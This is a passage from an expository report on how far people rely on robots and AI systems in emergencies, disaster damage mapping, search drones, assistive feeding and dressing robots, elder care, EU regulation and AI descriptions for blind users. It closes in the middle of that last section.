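People leaving a burning building have only minutes, so they have little chance to check a robot's directions, whereas an engineer who doubts an ultrasonic recording can usually scan the weld again. Few of them will have used an evacuation robot before. Disasters also change the surroundings, so a system's camera may record scenes unlike any in its training images, such as a corridor full of smoke or a street of houses without roofs.

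Disaster response without these systems also has problems. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, notes that some people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation of the World Trade Center began in 1993. In 2001, people there were told over loudspeakers to return to their desks. After hurricanes, the problem is too many images. Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025), in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, report that drone teams at recent disasters delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes a day, more than experts at the scene could interpret.

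### Following a robot that had already gone wrong

In the best-known test of reliance in an emergency, Robinette, Li and colleagues staged a fire for volunteers who did not know the study's purpose (*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, 2016). According to Georgia Tech's press release, *In emergencies, should you trust a robot?* (2016), each volunteer followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which led some volunteers into the wrong room first and drove around in a circle twice.

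The volunteers then completed a survey and read a magazine article behind a closed door while the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms. It directed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the doorway they had come in by, which was marked with exit signs.

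All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 it had guided badly minutes earlier. The researchers had expected those 13 to ignore it. Since all 13 followed, the zero-failure calculation used for crash-free miles gives a following rate of at least 79% with 95% confidence. The earlier mistakes could still have had an effect. If they had cut the rate from 100% to 90%, there would still have been about a one-in-four chance that all 13 followed.

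The team also tried other failures on a few more people. In one version, the robot stopped moving, and an experimenter told the participants that it had broken down. In another, during the emergency, the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. Participants questioned that instruction, but some obeyed it, and most did not take the safe route back the way they had come.

The researchers suggest that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure. Wagner, one of the researchers, said people seem to think such robots know more about the world than they do. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers were concerned that participants believed in the robot's stated purpose even after seeing it fail. Asking participants for their reasons would not be conclusive, because Wagner reports that people's recorded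 movements in these experiments often conflict with their accounts of what they did.

### Trust in the robot or in the experimenters

Participants may have trusted the university to keep them safe, since they knew they were in a study. They had also followed the same robot a few minutes earlier because the experimenters asked them to, so following it again may have seemed like part of the task. Wagner acknowledges that it is hard to stage a convincing emergency for people who know they are in an experiment, and that the data are of uncertain value if participants are not convinced.

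The breakdown trials are some evidence against this objection, because an experimenter had told those participants that the robot was broken. But there were very few of them, and they may have concluded that someone had repaired the robot. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people relied on the robot than that they trusted it. Evidence of reliance may be enough to raise a safety concern. People in a real office block would probably assume that the owner or the fire service had checked the robot, and misplaced trust in either could send them towards a blocked exit, just as misplaced trust in the robot could.

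Later results vary widely. Wagner describes a virtual experiment in which a robot led remote participants to a meeting room, with or without mistakes, before an emergency occurred. Some participants then saw a crowd running away from the exit the robot recommended. The table shows how many followed the robot's guidance.

| Situation | One robot leads the person all the way | Robots at fixed points give directions |
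|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No earlier mistake, crowd runs the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd runs the other way | Under 12% | 3% |

Here, earlier mistakes did reduce reliance on a robot that led the way, but other people's behaviour had a larger effect. Wagner also cites another group's physical experiment, in which only about 12% of evacuees followed the robot.

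A larger physical experiment came closer to the 2016 result. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning during a study with 112 people, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. They report that 95.28% followed, which matches 101 out of 106 people, so the figure probably excludes a few participants. This is good evidence that people will follow a robot when an alarm sounds around them, but it doesn't show what they do after watching the robot fail. The 2016 finding on that point still depends on small numbers.

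Screen-based experiments may understate reliance because participants at home are not in danger. These experiments also included a fleeing crowd, which the 2016 participants did not see. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), from the same research group, proposes using virtual reality to study the many factors that the physical experiments left unexplored.

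Whether it is a mistake to follow an evacuation robot depends on how accurate the robot is. If 80% of a building's occupants would find a safe exit unaided and the robot points the right way 95% of the time, everyone should follow it. But these robots usually need a map of the exits beforehand, and Wagner warns that a robot could lead people to an exit that no longer exists. If a collapse cuts the robot's accuracy to 60%, people would do better on their own, but the robot would look and sound the same.

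Two of Wagner's design principles for evacuation robots can conflict. One is to do no harm, which means that using no robot is better than using one that might increase the risk. The other is to be authoritative, so that people comply. An authoritative manner gets hesitant people moving, but they will follow the robot just as readily when it is wrong. Penn State's *CAREER* project aims to develop evacuation robots that help people match their trust to what the robot can do.

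### Damage maps after Debby and Helene

Responders who use drone damage maps have more time than evacuees, and a specialist can check the output before anyone acts on it. In 2024 a Texas A&M University group used a learned system to assess buildings after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in Florida. Manzini and colleagues describe it as the first such system for drone images to see operational use in federally declared disasters. It works in five steps:

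1. A drone team photographs the area, and software joins the photographs into a single map.
2. The researchers lay existing building outlines over the map and adjust those that are out of place.
3. A neural network assigns each pixel a damage class: no damage, minor damage, major damage, destroyed, or unclassified, which mostly means that no building is visible.
4. Software combines the pixels inside each outline into one label for the building.
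5. A researcher inspects every result before it goes to emergency managers.

The network took about 18 minutes to process 415 buildings, 222 after Debby and 193 after Helene. That is less than three seconds per building, but it excludes the time needed to transfer images, correct outlines and check results. If a person needed one minute to check each building, checking 415 would take about seven hours, and checking 14,000 would take nearly six 40-hour weeks. Manzini and colleagues say that relying on their own team for this oversight is not sustainable.

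To measure accuracy, the group trained eight networks on 17,624 labelled buildings from six disasters and tested them on 4,092 buildings from four others. This is a fairer test than holding back images from the same storms, because every new disaster is unfamiliar. The best network had a macro F1 score of 0.554, against 0.175 for random guessing. For a single damage class,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of buildings given that label that deserve it, and R is the share of buildings deserving the label that receive it. The macro score averages F1 over the five classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. If 60% of a network's "major damage" labels were right and it found half of the buildings with major damage, its F1 for that class would be about 0.55. A responder who acted on such labels without checking them would often go to the wrong house.

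The deployment exposed problems that the test score did not reflect. Image detail ranged from 1.65 to 25.3 centimetres per pixel, so a roof tile 30 centimetres wide might span 18 pixels in one set of images and barely one in another. *Challenges and Research Directions* (2025) explains that the flights followed the priorities of the agencies in charge rather than the needs of the network. Misaligned building outlines reduced performance by at least 39.1% until someone corrected them. Poor wireless connections delayed the images, and emergency managers could not use the first output formats.

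The group also trained 91 practitioners from 57 agencies, who asked only one question about how the researchers had evaluated the model. They cared more about whether its output would fit their existing work. Of the 21 who completed a survey, nine expected to use the system in the next hurricane season, 11 said maybe and one said no. Manzini and colleagues conclude that researchers need measures closer to practitioners' concerns, such as whether decisions become faster and better. They have not yet measured whether the system improved the speed or quality of decisions.

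Responders' use of a related model for roads shows why accuracy matters even to people who don't ask about it. *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025) reports that, during the same hurricanes, practitioners immediately inspected places the model marked as damaged but largely ignored roads it labelled clear. They therefore lost a little time to false alarms but were unlikely to catch damage the model had missed. The same is true of a weld analyst who reads only the flagged data, but on the roads an ambulance crew may discover the error when it reaches a fallen tree.

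### What disagreement between labels does to an accuracy figure

All these scores compare the network's output with labels that people assigned from aerial images. In *Now you see it, Now you don't*, Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) tested how much such labels depend on whether the images come from a drone or a satellite. They compared the labels that annotators had given, on the same damage scale, to drone and satellite images of 15,814 buildings in areas hit by Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. The satellite images were taken between five days before and two days after the drone images.

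The drone and satellite damage labels differed for 29.02% of the buildings. This is the lowest of four estimates because, for the many buildings that appeared in several satellite images, it was calculated using whichever image agreed with the drone label. Using the satellite image closest in time to the drone flight gave 32%. Satellite images generally showed less damage. When the drone images showed major damage, satellite annotators labelled the building as having minor or no damage about 2.4 times as often as major damage. The two sources gave similar totals for destroyed buildings.

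Labels from two satellite images of the same building differed only 7.4% of the time, which suggests that inconsistency between annotators explains little of the gap. However, reviewers examined all the satellite images of each building together, which probably made those labels more consistent.

Drone labels can be wrong too, even though drone images are about ten times as detailed. Neither camera can capture floodwater damage inside a house, and the audit had no ground inspections to compare with. Where the labels for a building differ, at least one is wrong. The two error rates must therefore add up to at least 29%, so at least one source must mislabel 14.5% of buildings or more.

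That uncertainty also affects the measured accuracy of any model tested on the labels. Suppose a model matches the labels for 80% of buildings, and the labels themselves are wrong for 15%. If the model repeats all those mistakes, its true accuracy is 65%. If it gets every mislabelled building right, its true accuracy is 95%. Responders who are shown only "80% accurate" would not see this range. A model that reproduced one source's labels perfectly would match about 71% of the other's.

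Manzini and colleagues argue that a 10% gain in agreement with the labels has questionable value when the sources disagree by 29%. The gain could still be real, because the disagreement is concentrated in some damage classes, but only ground inspections could confirm it. The researchers recommend testing systems against labels suited to the decision, giving a range of possible labels where images are ambiguous, and telling decision makers that a ground inspector may reach a different conclusion.

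Mistakes in labelling damage from drone images have already harmed people, even without AI. After Hurricane Laura in 2020, officials in Lake Charles, Louisiana, relied too heavily on drone images, using them in place of physical inspections. People mislabelled the damage, and repairable houses were demolished as a result. In response, the agencies involved rejected virtual inspections for future disasters.

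### Standard tests for response robots

A fire department buying a robot can consult standardised tests. The American standards institute NIST breaks emergency missions into basic tasks and develops a test for each, which the standards body ASTM then publishes. The tests cover mobility, dexterity, sensing, endurance and radio communication, among other things. Buyers can compare robots tested in different places, because everyone uses the same apparatus and procedure.

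In one driving test, an operator steers the robot along a 24-metre line and around obstacles, and the tester records each lap as a success or a fault. To show 80% reliability with 80% confidence, the test form (NIST, 2021) requires at least 10 repetitions without a fault, 20 with one fault or 30 with three. This is slightly stricter than necessary, because a robot that failed one lap in five would have only an 11% chance of completing 10 clean laps, and 80% confidence allows a 20% chance. But 80% reliability is a modest standard for a robot that may have to carry a camera into a collapsed building and return.

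Operators work remotely and cannot see the apparatus, so the score depends on the robot, its controls and the operator. A robot that performs well with the manufacturer's expert may do worse with a firefighter who has had two days' training. Agencies can therefore also use the tests to train operators and measure their progress.

The tests establish much less about learned perception. *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (Jacoff, 2022) presents a sensing test that uses a chart of Landolt rings, which are circles with a gap, like those on some opticians' charts. Over 30 repetitions, the test measures how much detail comes through the robot's camera and screen. A robot with an excellent camera could pass even if its software labels a dust-covered person as rubble.

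Search trials come closer to the real task. RoboCup (2021) describes a competition in which ground and aerial robots searched a 400-square-metre maze for simulated victims with signs of life. But the maze uses standardised obstacles, and developers can learn what its victims look like. Tests of perception in unfamiliar scenes are hard to repeat, because a scene stops being unfamiliar once developers have seen it. Nuclear inspectors deal with this by keeping the data for blind trials secret. A comparable test for disaster robots would need many hidden scenes covering smoke, dust, darkness and collapse.

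### Searching for missing people

Research on drone searches shows how much such a test could reveal. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) added simulated smoke, dust, glare, darkness and other conditions to two public sets of search-and-rescue images. It then tested three kinds of detector, each with an alert threshold set on clear images, as a search team would have to set it before a flight. The table gives recall, the share of people in the images that the detectors found, at the most severe level of each condition.

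| Condition | Recall across detectors and image sets |
|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 75–89% |
| Sun glare on water | 61–68% |
| Smoke | 15–41% |
| Dust | 5–16% |
| Low light | 0% |

The simulated low-light images had about 1/22 of the original light, which corresponds to dim dusk rather than full darkness. On 300 real night-time drone images, one detector found two of 759 people. These images showed city scenes, unlike the detector's training images, so darkness may not explain the whole failure. Training on moderately dark images raised recall in the simulated dusk to between 6% and 19%, but the retrained detector found only four of the 759 people in the real night images.

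Glare raised one detector's false alarms from 33 to 655, which an operator would notice. In low light, however, the screen showed no detections, just as it would over empty ground.

A search team may rule out the wrong area if it doesn't know that its drone's detector fails at dusk. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a missing hiker is in a certain valley, and a drone flies over it and detects nobody. If the detector finds 90% of people, the chance that the hiker is there falls to 13%, and the team should look elsewhere. If the detector can't find anyone because it is dusk, the chance is still 60%. Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend that suppliers report recall and false alarms separately for each condition. They also point out that a drone can measure ambient light directly, so a simple sensor could warn the team that the detector has stopped working.

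Benchmark scores can also overstate how well detectors perform in daylight searches. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) found that 66 of the 103 test images in one distributed version of a standard mountain-search dataset were identical to training images. They removed the duplicates and tested detectors on locations excluded from training. When they set a standard detector's threshold to allow one false alarm per image at one location, the detector produced up to 3.08 per image at other locations.

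When a larger model on the ground rechecked the 16 most promising image patches, recall rose from 44.9% to 53.7%, but the system would still miss nearly half of the people. The recheck did not reliably reduce false alarms, which averaged 0.64 per image. At two images a second, that would be about 77 a minute, although many of them could come from a single bush.

Venkat and Anjali also flew a drone over volunteers. From 117 metres, the standard detector placed a person walking in red among its top 16 candidates in up to 92% of images. From 60 metres or higher, it did so in only 0% to 7.5% of images when the person wore earth-coloured clothes and was lying, sitting or partly under trees. A bright vest raised this to as much as 100% at 90 metres. These results come from a few clips at one site, but an injured hiker is more likely to be lying still than walking in red clothes.

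Detectors have also performed poorly in real searches. Venkat and Anjali report that Manzini and Murphy ran a detector with 84% recall on the mountain dataset over 18,759 images from the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, a missing hiker. It produced no useful lead, missed members of the search team and labelled bushes and rocks as people. On images from a police search over forest, other researchers' anomaly detectors had a precision below 3.5%, or more than 27 false alarms for every correct detection.

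A field trial had better results. In *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025), the detector found most of the people annotators had labelled in the images. That measure leaves out anyone the annotators could not see, such as a person under dense trees.

Other sensors can find some people whom ordinary cameras miss. One system combined thermal images taken along a drone's flight path to see through gaps in foliage. On predefined paths, it found 38 of 42 hidden people, with one false alert, but it flew at about one metre per second and covered only six hectares in eight flights. *Take Me Home, Wi-Fi Drone* (2026) describes a drone that searches for phone signals instead. The drone located all five test phones in a 16-hectare area within 13.5 minutes, but this works only if the missing person is carrying a working phone.

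## Assistive robots that touch and move people

Unlike a search drone, a robot that feeds or dresses people has to touch them. It must bring a fork to their lips or pull a sleeve over their elbow, and often the person cannot push it away.

Industrial robots protect workers largely by keeping their distance, slowing down or stopping when someone comes close. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, point out that a robot designed only to avoid contact may halt or withdraw so often that it is useless as a helper. A feeding robot, for example, could not feed anyone if it had to stay 10 centimetres from every face. Its designers have to decide what kinds of contact to allow, where on the body and with how much force, and what the robot should do when it cannot predict the result of contact.

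### From the plate to the mouth

*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues) describes a robot arm for people who need help eating. The arm attaches to a wheelchair or a hospital table, and the user controls it through a web page on their own phone or tablet. Two people with spinal cord injuries helped design it. Each bite involves five steps, each with its own hazards.

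| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | The user taps a piece of food in the camera image, a network proposes three outlines, and the user picks one | The outline is wrong, or the user taps the wrong button |
| Picking up | Software chooses one of seven fork movements | The fork misses, or the food falls off |
| Finding the face | Software looks for a face in the camera image | It misses the face, or reports one in the wrong place |
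| Approaching | The fork moves in a straight line to the mouth | The user coughs or turns, or the fork heads for an eye |
| Withdrawing | The arm moves back when the user says so or, if they prefer, when software sees an empty fork | The arm leaves after a partial bite |

Several safeguards do not depend on learned perception. The arm stops if it measures more than 1 newton of force, roughly the weight of a small apple, while approaching the face. The limit is 4 newtons for most other movements and higher for stabbing food. The user has an emergency stop button, and a separate program checks 60 times a second that the button and the force sensor are connected. The arm also stops if it goes half a second without an all-clear from this program. But a force limit takes effect only after the fork has touched something, and a touch that is harmless on the lip could injure an eye.

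Five people with motor impairments and one of the two co-designers each ate a meal with the robot in an office, a conference room or a cafeteria.

| User | Bites picked up | Problems the user resolved | Times researchers intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 15 of 19 | 8 | 1 |
| P2 | 24 of 37 | 2 | 10 |
| P3 | 31 of 45 | 7 | 7 |
| P4 | 30 of 34 | 22 | 3 |
| P5 | 23 of 29 | 5 | 1 |
| Co-designer | 14 of 18 | 3 | 2 |
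| Total | 137 of 182 | 47 | 24 |

The robot failed to pick up the food in a quarter of its attempts, which is mostly a nuisance. It was much better at bringing food to the mouth. For five of the six users, it always stopped where they could eat the bite. For the sixth, P1, it did so 94% of the time, which is consistent with one failure in 16 attempts.

The users resolved about two-thirds of the problems themselves, but that figure makes the system look better than it was. Pop-ups kept covering P4's screen, which raised the number of problems he resolved. With the other five users, researchers intervened 21 times and the users resolved 25 problems. The interventions included moving the plate, straightening the fork and restarting software, and someone who cannot move their arms could not do the first two alone.

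Four of the five participants and the co-designer agreed that they felt confident that they would stay safe. The paper reports no injuries, but by the 3/p rule, 137 bites without an injury would rule out only rates above about one in 46. At that rate, someone who takes 75 bites a day could be hurt daily. Some other recent trials are similarly small. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) tested its caregiving robots with five people per task, and *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes a five-day home trial of another feeding system with two users.

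The co-designer then used the robot at home for ten meals over five days. Light from windows and lamps interfered with the face detector, which at one point identified reflections on his forehead as a face, so a caregiver put a cap on him. In some lighting he refused to let the arm approach by itself because he did not want it near his eyes. He found a starting position from which a single joint movement would bring the fork to his mouth and controlled that movement himself.

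In the report's terms, this was correct rejection. He checked the face detector in each new setting and relied on it only where it worked, so his trust changed with the situation, which Lee and See call temporal specificity. However, he had helped develop the robot and is a co-author of the paper, and few new users would know how to check the face detector.

### A sleeve that hides the arm

Dressing involves longer contact, and as the sleeve moves up the arm, it blocks the camera's view of the elbow, where the cloth is most likely to catch. In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave their robot force readings as well as images. They trained its software in simulation, on arms that stayed still, and then retrained it with data from 192 real dressing attempts on eight people who moved.

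The researchers tested the robot on 12 other people in 264 trials, 168 of them with the new method. The participants waved, used a phone, scratched their heads or made up a movement while the robot pulled a long sleeve on. A trial ended if the force passed 18 newtons, the participant asked to stop, or the robot stopped making progress.

On average, the sleeve covered 85% of the arm. When people lowered their arm, it covered only 60% of the whole arm and 40% of the upper arm. The sleeve then hid almost the whole arm from the camera, and some participants pulled hard against the robot. In one failure, the cloth caught beneath the elbow. In another, the robot turned inwards while the sleeve was still on the forearm and got stuck in front of the person's body.

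Hao and colleagues report average coverage but not the number of failed trials, which a care home would need to know. An average of 85% could mean that every sleeve stopped a little short of the shoulder, or that 85 people in 100 were fully dressed and 15 never got a hand into the sleeve.

*Dressing in Motion* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that tracks the visible part of a person's arm from frame to frame and adjusts its path to match. Nine people took part, with 36 trials for each method. The new method got the arm into the sleeve in 32 trials (89%). Coverage was complete for four kinds of arm movement but averaged 77% when people used a phone and 50% when they reached out to receive an object. A version without motion tracking averaged 60% for that last movement, but six trials per movement are too few to show a real difference. Participants had to hold still until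 the hand was in the sleeve, which someone with a tremor may be unable to do.

### A safety margin for contact

Pagliarani and colleagues propose a way to express how close a robot is to pressing too hard:

margin = 1 − F / F_max

F is the contact force at that moment, and F_max is the largest force allowed for that person, task and part of the body. With a limit of 10 newtons, a pull of 4 newtons gives a margin of 0.6, a pull of 10 gives zero, and a pull of 12 gives −0.2, which violates the limit.

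A negative margin means the robot has already pulled too hard, so it also has to predict the result of each action. Its software estimates the range of margins an action might lead to and takes a pessimistic value from that range as a lower bound. The true minimum margin should fall below this bound at most a tolerated fraction α of the time. The robot may choose an action only if the action's lower bound is positive. If no action qualifies, the robot must switch to a fallback decided in advance.

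Here is an invented example for a sleeve near the elbow, with a limit of 10 newtons and α set at 5%.

| Action | Typical peak force | Peak force exceeded in 5% of cases | Typical margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull at normal speed | 5 N | 12 N | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Pull slowly | 4 N | 8 N | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Pull slowly with the elbow hidden | 4.5 N | 11 N | 0.55 | −0.1 |

When a robot helps someone dress, pulling the cloth at normal speed usually keeps the force well below the safe limit, but the robot must reject that speed because the cloth might catch. It can pull slowly while its camera sees the person's elbow. Once the camera loses sight of the elbow, even the force from slow pulling is too uncertain, so the robot has to use its fallback, perhaps easing the tension and calling for help. It stops because it can no longer predict the force well enough, even though the typical force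 is still about as far below the limit as before.

An α of 5% applies to each step, so the risk adds up over a sleeve. Hao and colleagues allowed up to 80 steps per sleeve, so if the lower bound were only just above zero at every step, the robot could exceed the limit four times per sleeve on average. Pagliarani and colleagues ask developers to state the period that α covers. Keeping the risk to 5% for a whole sleeve would mean about one violation in 1,600 steps. By the 3/p rule, demonstrating that rate would take about 4,800 independent steps without a violation.

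The margin also depends on F_max, and researchers choose very different limits. Hao and colleagues used 18 newtons, following an earlier dressing study, while Sun and colleagues used 120. A pull of 15 newtons has a margin of 0.17 under the first limit and 0.88 under the second. The two systems may not measure force in the same way, but a frail person's skin or a healing shoulder might need a lower limit than either. For a robot that hands cups of water to hospital patients, Pagliarani and colleagues recommend separate limits for different groups, with the cautious limit applied whenever a person's group is uncertain.

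Total force can also be a poor measure of harm. Five newtons spread over 20 square centimetres of sleeve is gentle, but the same force through a fork tip of one square millimetre produces 2,000 times the pressure. The formula also adds forces as vectors, so when two robot fingers squeeze a wrist equally from opposite sides, their forces cancel and the margin is a perfect 1 however hard they squeeze. Pagliarani and colleagues say that clamping and sharp contact need separate criteria. Their paper proposes a framework but does not test it on a robot.

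### People who cannot easily supervise or refuse

A fallback often requires the person receiving care to act. In *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025), a dressing robot paused when the force passed 35 newtons, and a chatbot asked the user for help. In one logged trial, the robot paused within five milliseconds, the user agreed to adjust the garment, and dressing resumed about five seconds later. If the user could not fix the snag, the robot returned to its starting position. Asking the user for help works if they can understand the question, answer it and free the cloth, but many people who need help with dressing cannot do all three.

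Even a simple stop signal can be hard to design. Some people in Nanavati and colleagues' study used voice control or a mouth-operated joystick, neither of which they could use while chewing. *WAFFLE* (2025), a study of when a robot should offer the next bite, reports that people stopped the robot by accident when they opened their mouths as the fork approached. When two people with motor impairments later tried the system at home, one chose the least assertive timing and the other the most assertive, so no single default setting would have suited both.

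When the person cannot supervise the robot, someone else has to judge whether it is reliable. An occupational therapist watched over the residents who tried a feeding robot in *Kiri-Spoon* (2025), and a researcher monitored the software at every meal in Nanavati and colleagues' study. Ordinary users will not have a therapist or researcher watching. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) explains that care home staff often interpret alerts and sensor data for residents. In private homes, relatives tend to handle setup and troubleshooting, and hours may pass between visits.

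In this arrangement, a nurse decides whether to trust the robot alone with a resident, but the resident is the one it may hurt. The nurse cannot feel how hard the sleeve is pulling, and a resident with dementia may not be able to say that it hurts, so weeks without a complaint are weak evidence that the robot is gentle.

The caregivers in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) expected robots to reduce back injuries and mistakes in delivering medication, but feared malfunctions and loss of control. The study concludes that care robots need continuous human oversight. Constant watching would cancel much of the saving in labour. An occupational therapist judged that the feeding robot had moved its home user from "dependent" to "supervision", where a caregiver stays on standby. One of his caregivers was able to do the laundry while he ate because he could supervise the robot himself.

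### What people in one nursing home wanted

For *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) asked 23 people at a Swiss nursing home (five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders) about a proposed robot that would remind residents of therapy sessions and walk with them to the therapy room. The researchers interviewed participants about each part of the task, asked them to choose the most important values from a set of cards, and held two group discussions. The robot would not dress or feed anyone, but similar conflicts would arise with one that did.

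Participants mentioned competence most often, followed by individuality, trust and safety. They worried most about falls. One therapist wanted a robot that residents could lean on if they felt dizzy, which would have to support a person's weight as well as guide them.

Staff and residents differed over what the robot should pass on. Caregivers wanted it to report on residents' physical and psychological condition, and both caregivers and therapists hoped it would carry information between the two groups. One resident said trust depended on the robot keeping their conversations confidential. Caregivers generally agreed that conversations should be confidential, except for information about a resident's condition. Zhong and Schmiedel warn that residents could come to feel that staff are watching them through the robot.

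One proposed solution is for the robot to ask for the resident's consent before telling staff that the resident seems unwell. This protects privacy when the resident can understand the question and the matter can wait. If the resident is confused or has just fallen, asking first could delay help or produce an unreliable answer. A care home could instead agree with each resident in advance which events the robot will always report, such as a fall, and which it will keep private.

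The groups agreed more about refusal. Everyone except the residents wanted the robot to encourage a reluctant person to attend therapy, but all accepted that the resident should have the final say. They agreed less about walking back alone afterwards, which some residents wanted to do, while one caregiver said that safety should come first for those who cannot judge the danger. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot should accept the resident's decision and notify staff, who can then step in. But residents may feel less free to refuse if they know that a nurse will come each time they do.

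The study records hopes for a robot that was not yet in service, and only five of the participants lived in the home. One of these residents said, "I want to be able to trust the decision made by the robot". The wish is reasonable, but it also suggests that a person who depends on others might readily defer to a machine.

### Relying too much and too little

Evidence of over-reliance on care robots comes mostly from brief encounters. Pagliarani and colleagues cite an experiment in which people followed irreversible and privacy-sensitive requests from a visibly faulty home robot, even though they rated it less reliable. Like the evacuation studies, the experiment shows that people may act on a robot's instructions without trusting it much. Pagliarani and colleagues also cite a caregiving study in which one short session with a soft robotic gripper raised people's trust in robots, although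 a soft gripper can still press too hard if its motor is strong.

Pagliarani and colleagues worry most about users who stop paying attention after many routine handovers, a problem that a single-session study cannot detect. They recommend supervised first sessions in which people experience what the robot can't do. For a feeding robot, such a session could include seeing the face detector fail under a bright lamp while the arm is switched off.

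People also reject these machines, sometimes with good reason. According to Nanavati and colleagues, all but two of the commercial feeding robots they discuss have gone off the market, possibly because the robots' fixed movements made them drop food or strain users' necks. In the home trial of their own robot, one caregiver said it was too limited for the user's diet. The user thought it would be reasonable for caregivers to feed him by hand if setup took too long. He had hoped to eat while working but found that the robot needed too much of his attention.

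Staff may reject a robot on a resident's behalf. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues warn that care homes may disable a capable system if its alerts add to the staff's workload, and they want developers to report false alarms per day and the time needed to recover from faults. A false alarm makes a nurse walk down the corridor unnecessarily, but switching the system off could deprive a resident of the chance to eat without help. Low expectations can also persist because people who avoid a robot never find out what it does well.

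### Which rules apply

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for these robots. Its current edition, from 2014, covers personal care robots, including those that physically assist or carry people. The second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was still a final draft in mid-2026. It extends the standard to service robots in both personal and professional use and addresses the conditions for physical contact with people. ISO says the new edition is not intended to cover industrial or medical applications.

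In the EU, whether a robot counts as a medical device depends largely on the purpose its manufacturer states. The Medical Devices Regulation covers products intended to treat or alleviate disease, or to compensate for an injury or disability. A robot arm sold to feed people who are paralysed could fall within that definition, while the same arm sold as a kitchen helper would not. Manufacturers can generally certify devices in the lowest risk class themselves, but higher classes need an assessment by an independent body.

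Robots that are not medical devices mainly come under EU machinery law. The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. ISS, Serbia's standards institute, lists both laws as related to the draft of ISO 13482. The regulation requires independent assessment when machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. That condition could be narrow. For example, the software that chooses fork movements for Nanavati and colleagues' robot keeps learning, but the robot's force limits and stop button are conventional, so it might not need independent assessment on that ground.

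The EU AI Act adds requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. AI in a regulated product generally falls into this class if it is a safety component, or is itself the product, and the product needs independent assessment. A medical device that its manufacturer can certify alone would not qualify by this route. For systems that do qualify, three articles deal directly with reliance:

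- Article 13 requires instructions that explain the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it, and to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and the instructions must state the accuracy.

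The Act sets no minimum accuracy, so the choice of measure matters. A feeding robot's maker could truthfully state how often the fork picks up food, but a caregiver would learn more about the danger from the rate of false face detections under different lighting.

These requirements were due to apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. Amendments that the European Parliament and Council agreed in 2026 move the date to 2 August 2028. The amendments would also stop the Act from applying directly to machinery and let the Commission set equivalent requirements under the Machinery Regulation. A feeding robot sold as a medical device and one sold as a household machine could therefore face similar duties under different laws.

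Articles 13 to 15 of the Act do not apply directly to road vehicles. Instead, the Commission must take their requirements into account when it writes new vehicle approval rules. Tesla's driver assistance system is therefore subject to rules such as UN Regulation 171.

The Act also allows information about a care robot to go to someone other than the person at risk. Article 13 addresses the "deployer", which in a nursing home is the organisation that runs it, not the resident whom the robot touches. Someone who uses a robot privately at home does not count as a deployer. If a daughter buys a feeding robot for her father, the manufacturer must still meet the applicable design requirements, but the Act does not require anyone in the house to oversee the robot.

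## AI descriptions for blind people who cannot check them

A blind person who asks a phone to read a medicine label cannot see the label to check the answer. Drivers and weld inspectors usually have some way to check a machine, even if they don't always do it, and someone whose sleeve a robot is pulling can at least feel the pull.

### From photograph to answer

Older apps for blind people recognised printed text or picked an object's name from a fixed list. Current ones, such as Be My AI and Microsoft's Seeing AI, use a multimodal language model, which takes in a picture and text and writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time. It picks each one partly at random from likely continuations, given the picture and the words so far. The model can therefore respond to almost any question about a picture, but it can also produce a fluent answer that the picture does not support, and the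 same photograph can produce different answers on different attempts.

A Be My AI user takes a photograph, hears a general description, and can then ask questions or send more photographs. In *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), 11 blind people used Be My AI in daily life for ten days. In a typical conversation, the user's questions totalled about 10 words and the app's answers about 160. A screen reader speaks the words in order, so the user can't skim for the one that matters as a sighted reader could.

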